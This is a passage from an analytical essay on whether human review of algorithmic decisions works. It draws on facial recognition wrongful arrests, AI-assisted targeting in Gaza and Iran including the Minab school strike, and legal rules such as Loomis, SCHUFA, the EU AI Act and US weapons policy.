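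The crew misidentified Flight 655. One of them reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport where the flight had taken off. Crew members then told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although their screens showed it climbing. The inquiry blamed stress and an unconscious tendency to make the data fit what they expected to see.

The crew misread what the system showed them. Calling this algorithm aversion would be misleading, since nobody knowingly ignored a correct recommendation. The case still shows that a person can add an error the machine had not made, the part of the formula that supporters of human review tend to forget. A program that fired only at aircraft whose recorded altitude and signals matched an attack might have spared the airliner, though the same kind of automation killed the British airmen fifteen years later.

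Telling crews to trust machines less, or to trust them more, would therefore have prevented one of these disasters but risked causing the other. The soldiers at the Patriot battery needed evidence from outside the system, and the sailors on the Vincennes needed a display that clearly showed when an aircraft was climbing.

### Lookalikes

Facial recognition provides the clearest recent evidence of people failing to catch a machine's mistakes. By June 2026, American police had wrongfully arrested at least 15 people after relying on false matches, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represents the Florida man and campaigns against the technology, but the cases are public and well documented.

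In each of these wrongful arrests, a person could have stopped the mistake. Face recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns similar faces, and police departments usually tell officers that they need evidence beyond a match to make an arrest. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, describe how this check failed in the first 14 cases. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect was visibly not. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man they wanted. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

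In at least seven cases, police put the software's match in a photo line-up and a witness picked it. The witness's choice is not independent confirmation, because the software selects people who look like the culprit. If it searches ten million photographs and one person in a million looks enough like the culprit to be matched, it will find about ten innocent lookalikes. Police then show the witness one of these with five other faces that do not particularly resemble the culprit. A witness with a fairly good memory will choose the lookalike, and this will happen more often as the software gets better at finding similar faces. An officer who compares the two photographs by eye has the same problem. Detectives in Maryland thought that Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, looked like a woman who had stolen from bank accounts in three counties, and Williams spent six months in jail.

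A useful check has to rely on evidence other than the face. Robert Dillon, the Florida man, lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where someone had tried to lure a child. An employee had said the suspect was a regular customer, and a search of licence plate records did not find Dillon's car nearby. The ACLU says police had this information but left it out when they asked a judge for a warrant. If so, the judge's review was also unlikely to catch the mistake, because the judge saw the match and the witness's choice but not the reasons to doubt them.

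Angela Lipps of Tennessee also spent six months in jail, after a false match by police in North Dakota. According to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026), her lawsuit alleges that police treated the match alone as sufficient grounds for arrest. Like Dillon and Kimberlee Williams, she lived far from the crime, and police might have cleared her by asking where she had been at the time.

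Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black. Biased software may be part of the reason, since tests have often found more false matches for people of colour. However, Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the best systems now show very small differences between groups. Better software would produce fewer false matches, but it wouldn't make officers more likely to investigate the ones that remain, and they might investigate less if they came to trust the software more.

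Fifteen known arrests do not show how often review fails, because nobody has counted the false matches that officers rejected. There may also be more wrongful arrests, since some innocent people probably pleaded guilty or never learned that software had picked them out. Fifteen arrests from 100,000 false matches would mean that officers caught nearly all of the errors, while 15 from 100 would be a much worse record. The cases do show that an error can get past several people, including an officer, a witness and a judge, when each relies on the one before.

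Police may act on a machine's error even when anyone could have spotted it. In February 2026, a camera in Sherwood, Arkansas, misread an SUV's licence plate, and officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat alone in the back, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026). The officers realised the mistake several minutes later, but they could have caught it without any training in AI by checking the plate before they drew their guns.

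## What AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran shows

Most of the evidence about human review in war comes from leaks, official denials and journalists' reconstructions. Armies keep their targeting records secret, and the people they kill by mistake cannot sue. An innocent person whom police arrest after a false match can sue, and the case may reveal who checked what. Much of the evidence from war concerns Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In both wars, people formally chose the targets while software sped up the search for them.

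### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army has used software called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to propose buildings to bomb. +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported that Gospel generated targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said later that year that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the software found 100 a day.

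Lavender rated people instead of buildings. Yuval Abraham of +972 described it in April 2024, drawing on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. As Fortune (2024) summarises his account, the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The training data included some civil defence workers, so the software may have learned to treat people like them as typical militants. A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on Lavender's list and alerted the army when they came home, often to their families.

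The most serious allegation, reported in the Longreads (2024) extract, was that the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. The officers said the army knew that Lavender was right only about 90 percent of the time. One officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Fortune could not verify these sources.

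The Israeli army, or IDF, rejected the account in a reply to *The Guardian*, which had published the allegations too:

| | +972's sources | The army |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that scores people as suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence |
| What its output is | A list that officers could adopt for strikes | Not a list of confirmed militants whom the army may attack |
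| How people review it | Often in seconds | Analysts must examine each target independently |

On the last point, both accounts could be true, because the army described its rules and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) presents both accounts. The army's reply contains no figures for how long reviews took.

The army also denied using AI to identify militants, which is harder to accept. A week after the +972 report, *The Guardian* described a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence colonel explained how his unit used machine learning to find new suspects who resembled known ones. He said people made the final decisions.

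The widely cited figure of 20 seconds is only one officer's estimate of the time he or she spent, and other units may have been more careful. The experiments by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky also give some reason to doubt that everyone approved whatever Lavender proposed, though they used hypothetical strikes. The army could settle the question by publishing logs of when officers opened and approved each file.

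### What a 20-second check could catch

If the allegations are accurate and one in ten of the 37,000 people on the list was not a militant, 3,700 people were listed wrongly. An officer who checks only that the target is a man can catch only the women among them. If women made up a tenth of the errors, the check would remove 370 people and leave 3,330. Spending a full minute on the same check would catch no more. To catch the rest, the officer would need different evidence, such as who was now using the phone that had led the software to a suspect.

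A more thorough check would have been feasible. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 people would take 18,500 hours, which 50 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in about 46 days. At 20 seconds each, the list would take about 206 hours, or half a working day for the same analysts. So if reviews really lasted seconds, commanders chose speed when the software did not require it. They may have had a reason, since a militant could move house or attack someone during those 46 days.

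Many of the deaths in Gaza would have happened even if Lavender had identified militants more accurately. The +972 report describes a permissive policy on civilian casualties, and Where's Daddy? helped the army strike men at home. If a commander accepts the deaths of a militant's wife and four children, five civilians die even when Lavender has identified the militant correctly. A more accurate program would have spared the men wrongly marked as militants, and their families, but not the families of the men it marked correctly.

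### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System software in their campaign against Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also picked the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack and with which munitions.

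Fortune (2026) reported that Maven contained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is unclear how many of these the model found and how many it took from existing files and ranked.

Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike, but Congress has not confirmed that this always happened. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that he did not know enough to tell whether a person approved every strike and was "not looking for detail like that". More than 120 House Democrats asked what part AI had played in selecting targets and making legal judgments,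 according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*.

Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US campaign in Iran and more than 2,000 within the first week. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, called this nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a total of 13,000 by the end of the first month.

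One team working around the clock to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten teams splitting the same targets would have had about 14 minutes per target. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed targets, so the number of teams is an assumption.

The calculation also assumes that all the review took place on the day of the strikes, which is almost certainly wrong. Planners prepare targets before a war, and some of the Iranian targets had been on file for more than ten years. Ten desks starting a month earlier would have had about seven hours for each target. The first-day total therefore shows how fast the United States attacked, but it is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reviewing each file.

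The remaining 12,000 targets are better evidence of haste, since staff had to find more of them during the fighting. They average about 414 a day over 29 days, which would give each of ten desks about 35 minutes per target. That could be enough for a tank in the desert, but not for a city building whose use may have changed.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. Journalists have reconstructed much of what went wrong, relying mostly on unnamed officials.

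The site was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base together. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The American target database still listed the building as military.

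In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But nobody had connected that tool to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and government auditors criticised the system's long-standing faults in 2020.

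Staff had another chance to catch the error, because the software they used to develop targets included alerts to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab reports that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, officials repeatedly ignored these alerts for the sake of "expediency". American doctrine also provides for "target vetting", a check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

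The Pentagon had also weakened the offices that might have questioned the target. Particle News, a news aggregator, mentions recent cuts and findings by the Pentagon's inspector general that oversight of civilian harm had suffered. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a resolution in Congress to impeach Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cites his move to repeal the military's civilian-protection requirements before the strike. Staff who specialise in civilian harm might have compared the target list with a list of schools, but nobody has shown that they would have reached the school's entry in time.

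Death tolls for the school strike range from 156 to 182. The lowest is the local prosecutor's final count, which Crust News breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168, while The New Arab cites them for 168 children and 14 teachers. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180. The prosecutor's count is probably the best available because it is the most detailed and fits the figures of a United Nations fact-finding mission. The mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two strikes, 22 of them in another town, leaving at least 156 at the school.

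### An unpublished investigation

The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. By early March, an initial inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the full report in April and that Central Command then held it, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. In May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end". In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until he handed over the report (ABC News, 2026, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*).

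In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the 3 November elections, a decision also covered in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). According to Crust News' summary of the Bloomberg story, the report blames flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI.

The United Nations mission published its own findings in September. It concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, which rules out a stray shot aimed at the base next door. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Its report, quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, calls the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and says the United States was reckless, which bears on criminal liability. The findings are not binding on any court, and the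 American government rejects them.

### Human error and the speed of the software

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. By June he was saying that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Maven project, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

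Much of the evidence supports them. People left an entry uncorrected for about ten years, left two databases unconnected and ignored alerts, all of which could happen without AI. The software did better than its users in one respect, since it warned them that the intelligence was old.

Speed could still have made the consequences worse. Suppose an army plans to strike 1,000 targets, and 20 of the entries on its list are out of date. If it strikes 100 a day, it will hit about two of the outdated targets on the first day. If it then learns of the mistake and stops to check the rest, it can spare the other 18. An army that strikes all 1,000 on the first day has the same error rate per strike, but it hits all 20 before anyone can discover the mistake and check the list.

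Something similar may have happened in Iran. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake at Minab had occurred. By then American forces had struck many hundreds of other targets, and nobody has published how many of those targets had equally old entries.

In O'Connor's article, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says that reviewers have very little time to check that a target is legitimate, and that a single design flaw can have large effects because software now does so much of the work of combining intelligence. A program would have such a flaw if it merged data from many sources without showing how old each piece is. An officer who sees radar data from this morning and a building label from 2013 on the same map may assume that both are current. If investigators blame reliance on AI, they may mean this kind of mistake, but they could also mean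 that officers assumed Maven had already checked the list.

Giving the officer who approved the strike more time might not have saved the school. *The New York Times* reported that the images used were seven years old, according to The Decoder. If so, they dated from about 2019, three years after the fence appeared, and should already have shown it. The United Nations mission also considered the school "clearly identifiable". A careful person could perhaps have caught the error even with old images, but only by asking whether the label was right, and someone with 14 minutes to confirm a naval facility may spend all of them planning how to hit it.

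Giving the machine more authority would not have saved it either, because an autonomous weapon working from the same database would have attacked the same coordinates. A different kind of software might have helped. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing each target with public sources such as Google Maps and having a person review anything odd. If that flagged 50 of 1,000 targets, ten people could review them in a morning, at half an hour per target. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

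### The missing comparison

The Minab strike disproves the idea that a formal human decision is enough to protect civilians. But one case cannot show that software made such errors more common. That would require knowing how often armed forces hit the wrong building when they choose targets by hand.

They certainly did so before AI. In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a nearby Yugoslav military supply office but got its location wrong, and the databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer who doubted the location raised his concerns but failed to stop the attack. The Minab case also involved an old record and a warning that did not reach the right person, although the planners in 1999 had no language model and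 far fewer targets to consider.

The Belgrade bombing makes it less likely that AI was necessary for the error at Minab, but it doesn't show that AI was harmless. If targeting by hand puts two wrong buildings on a list of 100 and targeting with software puts ten on a list of 1,000, the software has halved the error rate but produced five times as many wrong targets. Whether the error rate or the number of wrong targets matters more depends on what the army would otherwise have done with the additional targets: struck them by slower means or left them alone.

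Gaza is even harder to interpret. The army used Gospel and Lavender in a larger war than any it had fought there before, under rules that +972's sources describe as unusually permissive. A high death toll could come from bad software, hurried review, or commanders who accepted more civilian deaths, and the toll alone is not enough to separate these causes.

Lewis thinks that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. Checks after the Minab strike have been poor. According to Crust News, CNN reported in July that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review, and quoted an official who accused Central Command of blocking others from looking into the strike.

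An army could make part of the comparison without waiting for a disaster. It could take a random sample of target files that staff prepared by hand and another of files prepared with software, and have a separate team check both against new evidence without knowing which was which. The team would only need to check whether each building was correctly identified, not find out who had died. If the true error rates were 2 percent and 1 percent, the team could usually detect the difference with about 2,300 files of each kind, which is less than a fifth of the number of targets the United States struck in Iran in a month.

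## What the law requires when courts and police use algorithms

Defendants, unlike most victims of an air strike, can challenge a decision in court, but whether this helps them depends on what the law requires of the person who decided. Many rules forbid decisions based "solely" on software, but Green points out that a clerk can satisfy a literal reading of such a rule by clicking "approve." A stronger rule would let a court determine whether the official considered the case or only signed off on it.

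### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, which rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

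Loomis argued that the score had denied him a fair procedure because he could not examine its secret formula, because it described groups of offenders instead of him, and because it took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected these arguments. The court reasoned that he could still check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report and dispute the result. But it limited how judges may use COMPAS:

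- They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- A score may not be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision.
- They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.
- Any report with a score must warn them that the formula is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups and not individuals, that it may rate minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often, that nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing.

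The ruling also lets judges use a low score to keep someone out of prison, which is hard to reconcile with the first limit. If two burglars would both normally go to prison and a judge spares one of them because of his low score, the other goes to prison partly because his score was high.

The demand for independent reasons comes closest to requiring real judgment, but a judge can nearly always cite the crime and the defendant's record. Loomis's judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score, and the higher court accepted this. That may well have been true, but people are bad at knowing what they would have decided if they hadn't seen a number. Chief Justice Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a difference outsiders cannot observe. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to assess the tool's strengths and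 weaknesses on the record. She noted that her own court got few answers when it asked how COMPAS works, and that it refused to accept a brief from the tool's maker.

Critics doubt that the warnings will change much. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin predicts that a high score will still make a minimum sentence much less likely. Evidence from Virginia shows that judges do not always follow scores, so some may take the warnings seriously. But readers can't tell from the record which judges did, because a judge who ignores the warnings can write the same conventional paragraph of reasons as one who heeds them.

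### Virginia's statute

Virginia has a law on the use of AI in criminal justice decisions, from bail and prosecution to sentencing and parole. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the judge or other responsible official to make each decision, and forbids any decision without "the involvement of a human decision-maker". It defines AI tools to include any algorithm that analyses data to make recommendations or predictions, which is broad enough to cover a simple risk score.

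The original bill went further by barring an AI tool's output from being the "sole basis" for a decision, according to the summary in Plural Policy's *HB 1642* (2025). BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025) records that the governor recommended changes and the House of Delegates accepted them by 96 votes to 0. The enacted text contains no such ban, although MultiState's *AI Policy Overview Virginia* still describes the law as containing one.

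If a judge read only the score and signed the order, the defendant could argue under the original wording that the score was the sole basis for the decision. The enacted wording lets the state answer that a human decision-maker was involved. The defendant could reply that someone who only signs has not "made" the decision, but the statute sets no standard for how much time, information or thought a decision requires. It preserves existing legal objections to AI advice and adds none. The bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, told WVTF in *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025) that he wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on AI. The enacted law mainly stops courts from removing the judge altogether, which no American court was doing.

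Utah and California passed narrower laws in 2025 about police reports that officers write with AI. Both require officers to confirm in writing that they have reviewed the text. California also requires police to keep the first AI draft, a small but useful addition because a defence lawyer can compare the draft with the final report and see whether the officer corrected anything.

### Arrests after a facial recognition match

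American limits on facial recognition are often easier to enforce because they concern the evidence for an arrest, which a court can examine without asking what the officer was thinking. Washington State and Maryland forbid police to use a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion required for an arrest. Virginia goes further for warrant applications, where police may not use a match to establish probable cause at all, though a defendant may use one as evidence of innocence.

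Under these rules, police can still put the matched person in a photo line-up and cite the witness's choice as separate evidence, as they did in several of the wrongful arrests described earlier.

Detroit closed this gap in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested. The settlement, which binds only Detroit, forbids police to arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed by a line-up. Officers need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold the line-up. An officer could still gather that evidence carelessly, but could not meet the requirement just by signing off on the match.

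### "Solely automated" decisions in the European Union

European law has used the word "solely" since the 1990s. In 1992, the European Commission justified an early version of the rule by saying that "human judgment must have its place", according to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025). The French law that inspired the rule was stricter for courts. As worded in 2014, it forbade a court to base a decision assessing someone's behaviour on an automated evaluation of their personality, even if a judge took part.

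The main rule for police, prosecutors and criminal courts is now Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, a set of EU data protection standards that each member state must put into its own law. Article 11 forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A state may authorise exceptions by law, but it must provide safeguards, including at least the right to have a person intervene.

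A similar ban in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies outside criminal justice. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) notes that the ban appears not to cover systems that only advise a person, and that its predecessor was a "dead letter".

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) then strengthened the ban in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A German lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA would not tell her how it weighted the information about her, calling this a trade secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing the score was an automated decision if the score played a "determining role" in what the lender did. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The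 CJEU reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, companies could avoid the ban by dividing the work. The applicant would also lose her right to an explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the lender would not know how the score worked.

### Whether SCHUFA applies to criminal courts

The SCHUFA ruling interprets the GDPR, so it does not directly settle what Article 11 means. But Article 11 is worded much like the GDPR article in that case. A defendant with a secret risk score also has the same problem as the woman who wanted a loan, because the company refuses to explain the score and the judge is unable to. Nathan Genicot, in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), thinks the ruling's reasoning extends to any score that one body produces and another uses, including when those bodies are public. Lölfing and Boardman report in *CJEU confirms preparatory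 acts can be automated individual decisions* that Hamburg's data protection regulator has also applied the reasoning to AI decision systems in general, but they object that a score may be only one factor among several.

Judges can make that objection more convincingly than lenders, because they usually hear the defendant and give reasons that a higher court can review, whereas a lender may reject everyone below a threshold. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) describes a Dutch court's ruling on SyRI, a government system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud. The court found that a risk report significantly affected people but left open whether it was an automated decision. That ruling came before SCHUFA, and a court might be more willing to settle the question now.

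Genicot points out that, under the CJEU's test, the same score can be a decision for one lender and only advice for another. In criminal justice, a score could count as an automated decision in one courtroom and not in the next, depending on how heavily each judge relies on it. That would be inconvenient for the software's supplier, but it is the right result if the law is meant to protect people from nominal oversight, since only one of the two judges may be exercising real oversight.

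### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires companies that provide high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

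Awareness is a weak requirement, because a provider may try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should not be enough, since Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective. But they accept that violations would be hard to prove. One wrong decision doesn't show that a reviewer was biased, and a court would probably need experts to examine the working conditions and how long reviewers spent on each decision. Much of what causes automation bias, such as a heavy workload, is outside the provider's control. A separate article requires the police force or court using the system to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

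The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Member states can exempt police from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate. Even where it applies, two officers who compare the same pair of photographs may make the same mistake. The European Commission's *Article 26* also forbids police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a match from recorded images. On a literal reading, police could satisfy this rule by adding a line-up built around the match, as they could in Maryland.

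None of these duties applies yet. For listed uses, including some in law enforcement, the EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Since February 2025, however, the EU has banned the use of AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. "Solely" refers to the evidence behind the prediction, so an official's approval would not make it lawful.

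### The United Kingdom's different approach

British police used to follow a rule much like Article 11. *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, from the British data protection regulator (the ICO), explains that they could not take a significant decision by solely automated means unless the law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this rule by amending the *Data Protection Act* (2018), and the change took full effect on 5 February 2026.

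Police may now generally automate significant decisions, but the old restriction still applies to decisions that use sensitive information, such as race, health, and biometric data that identifies someone. Police must tell the person affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. They may skip these steps where necessary, for instance to protect an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

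Suppose a police force offers some offenders a treatment course instead of prosecution, and its software automatically excludes anyone with a high reoffending score. Under the old rule, the force would have needed a law that required or authorised this. Now, if the score uses no sensitive information, the force needs only to provide the safeguards. Public Law Project objected in its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that people would lose a right not to have computers make such decisions about them.

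The Act is better than the European rules in one respect, because it defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". A clerk who clicks "approve" should therefore not count as meaningful involvement. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance for public bodies, also calls for review that is more than a "token gesture". But the Act does not define "meaningful", and a minister may decide what counts by regulation, with Parliament's approval. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports criticism that the law encourages token human involvement. The incentive is that a police force avoids having to provide the safeguards if it persuades a court that its review is meaningful.

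### A judge who follows the score 98 percent of the time

Suppose a judge uses software that recommends prison for people with high risk scores and probation for everyone else. She follows its recommendation in 980 of 1,000 cases and always writes a paragraph of reasons.

A judge who agrees with the software in 980 of 1,000 cases may still be judging for herself. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the Public Safety Assessment in 70 percent of cases without seeing it. If this judge would also have agreed in 700 cases on her own, the software changed at least 280 of her decisions, but if she would have agreed in 970, it may have changed only 10. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a risk score in about 10 percent of cases, which makes her 2 percent suspiciously low, although the department's figure is for risk ratings, not sentences.

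It also matters which recommendations she rejects. If 100 of the 1,000 people have high scores and all 20 of her rejections spare someone in that group, 80 of the 100 go to prison, which is short of the "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA ruling. If all 20 rejections instead send people with low scores to prison, all 100 people with high scores go to prison too.

| Rule, if it applied to her | Has anyone broken it? |
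|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Yes, if the score decided who went to prison. Proving it would be hard, because she gives other reasons each time. |
| Virginia's statute | Probably not. A judge was involved in every decision. |
| Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive | Possibly, if a court extends SCHUFA to sentencing, finds that the score played a determining role, and no national law authorises the practice. |
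| Article 14 of the AI Act | No. It does not apply yet, and will concern whether the system lets her oversee it properly, not how often she agrees. |
| The UK's Data Protection Act | Not merely because she follows the score. If her involvement is not meaningful, the court must provide the safeguards, and it breaks the law if it doesn't. |

Article 11 is therefore the most promising rule for a defendant, but only if judges accept an argument that the CJEU made about loans. *Loomis* sets the clearest limit on how judges may use a score, but Wisconsin requires a defendant to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the judge relied on something improper. That is hard to show because an appeal normally concerns one sentence, while a judge's pattern appears only across hundreds of sentences.

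A defence lawyer would need the court's records to prove that a judge was deferring to the software's score. The best evidence might come from a software failure. If the judge's sentences matched what the software would have recommended only 70 percent of the time during a three-month failure, and the match rate returned to 98 percent once it was working again, she would find it hard to maintain that the score was just one factor among many.

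## What states require for human judgment over weapons

Unlike defendants, whose lawyers can ask for court records, the people an army attacks rarely get to see its files or bring a case. Human judgment in war therefore depends mostly on what armed forces require of themselves before they fire. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply to them. The United States also has its own detailed policy, and governments have argued since 2014 about whether to add more rules.

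### What the laws of war ask of a decision

Anyone who plans an attack has to follow three rules:

- Distinction: attack only fighters and military objects, and treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.
- Proportionality: do not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- Precaution: do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive.

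The fullest version is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as binding custom.

These rules apply to people. The protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to check targets. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* concludes that a weapon need not make legal judgments as long as the people who use it obey the law. The Red Cross agrees that the rules apply to people, but concludes that people must be able to make these judgments about the attack that actually happens.

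In effect, the two sides disagree about how long before a strike a person may make the required judgment. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy a radar on an empty hillside, where there is a 5 percent chance in any hour that civilians will arrive and stay. The chance that civilians are there is under 1 percent if the weapon strikes within ten minutes, but about 26 percent if it strikes after six hours. The commander may have checked the hillside equally carefully in both cases, but the later strike relies on six-hour-old information.

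The duty to call off an attack applies once a problem becomes apparent, so it seems to favour commanders who know less. A commander who gets no video from the weapon after launch won't see the problem. The duty to choose weapons carefully partly closes this loophole. Choosing a weapon that nobody can recall may itself break the law if the commander had a recallable one that would have worked as well. But if the enemy is jamming every radio link, the commander may have no such alternative.

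### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right amount of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Judgment means deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not controlling it manually. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a particular area for an hour may therefore have exercised enough judgment, even though nobody approves the individual target.

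This is why the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Public statements can obscure this. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive also covers weapons that choose their own targets once activated. The official may have meant that a person decides to activate the weapon, but by that definition even the Harpy has a human in the loop.

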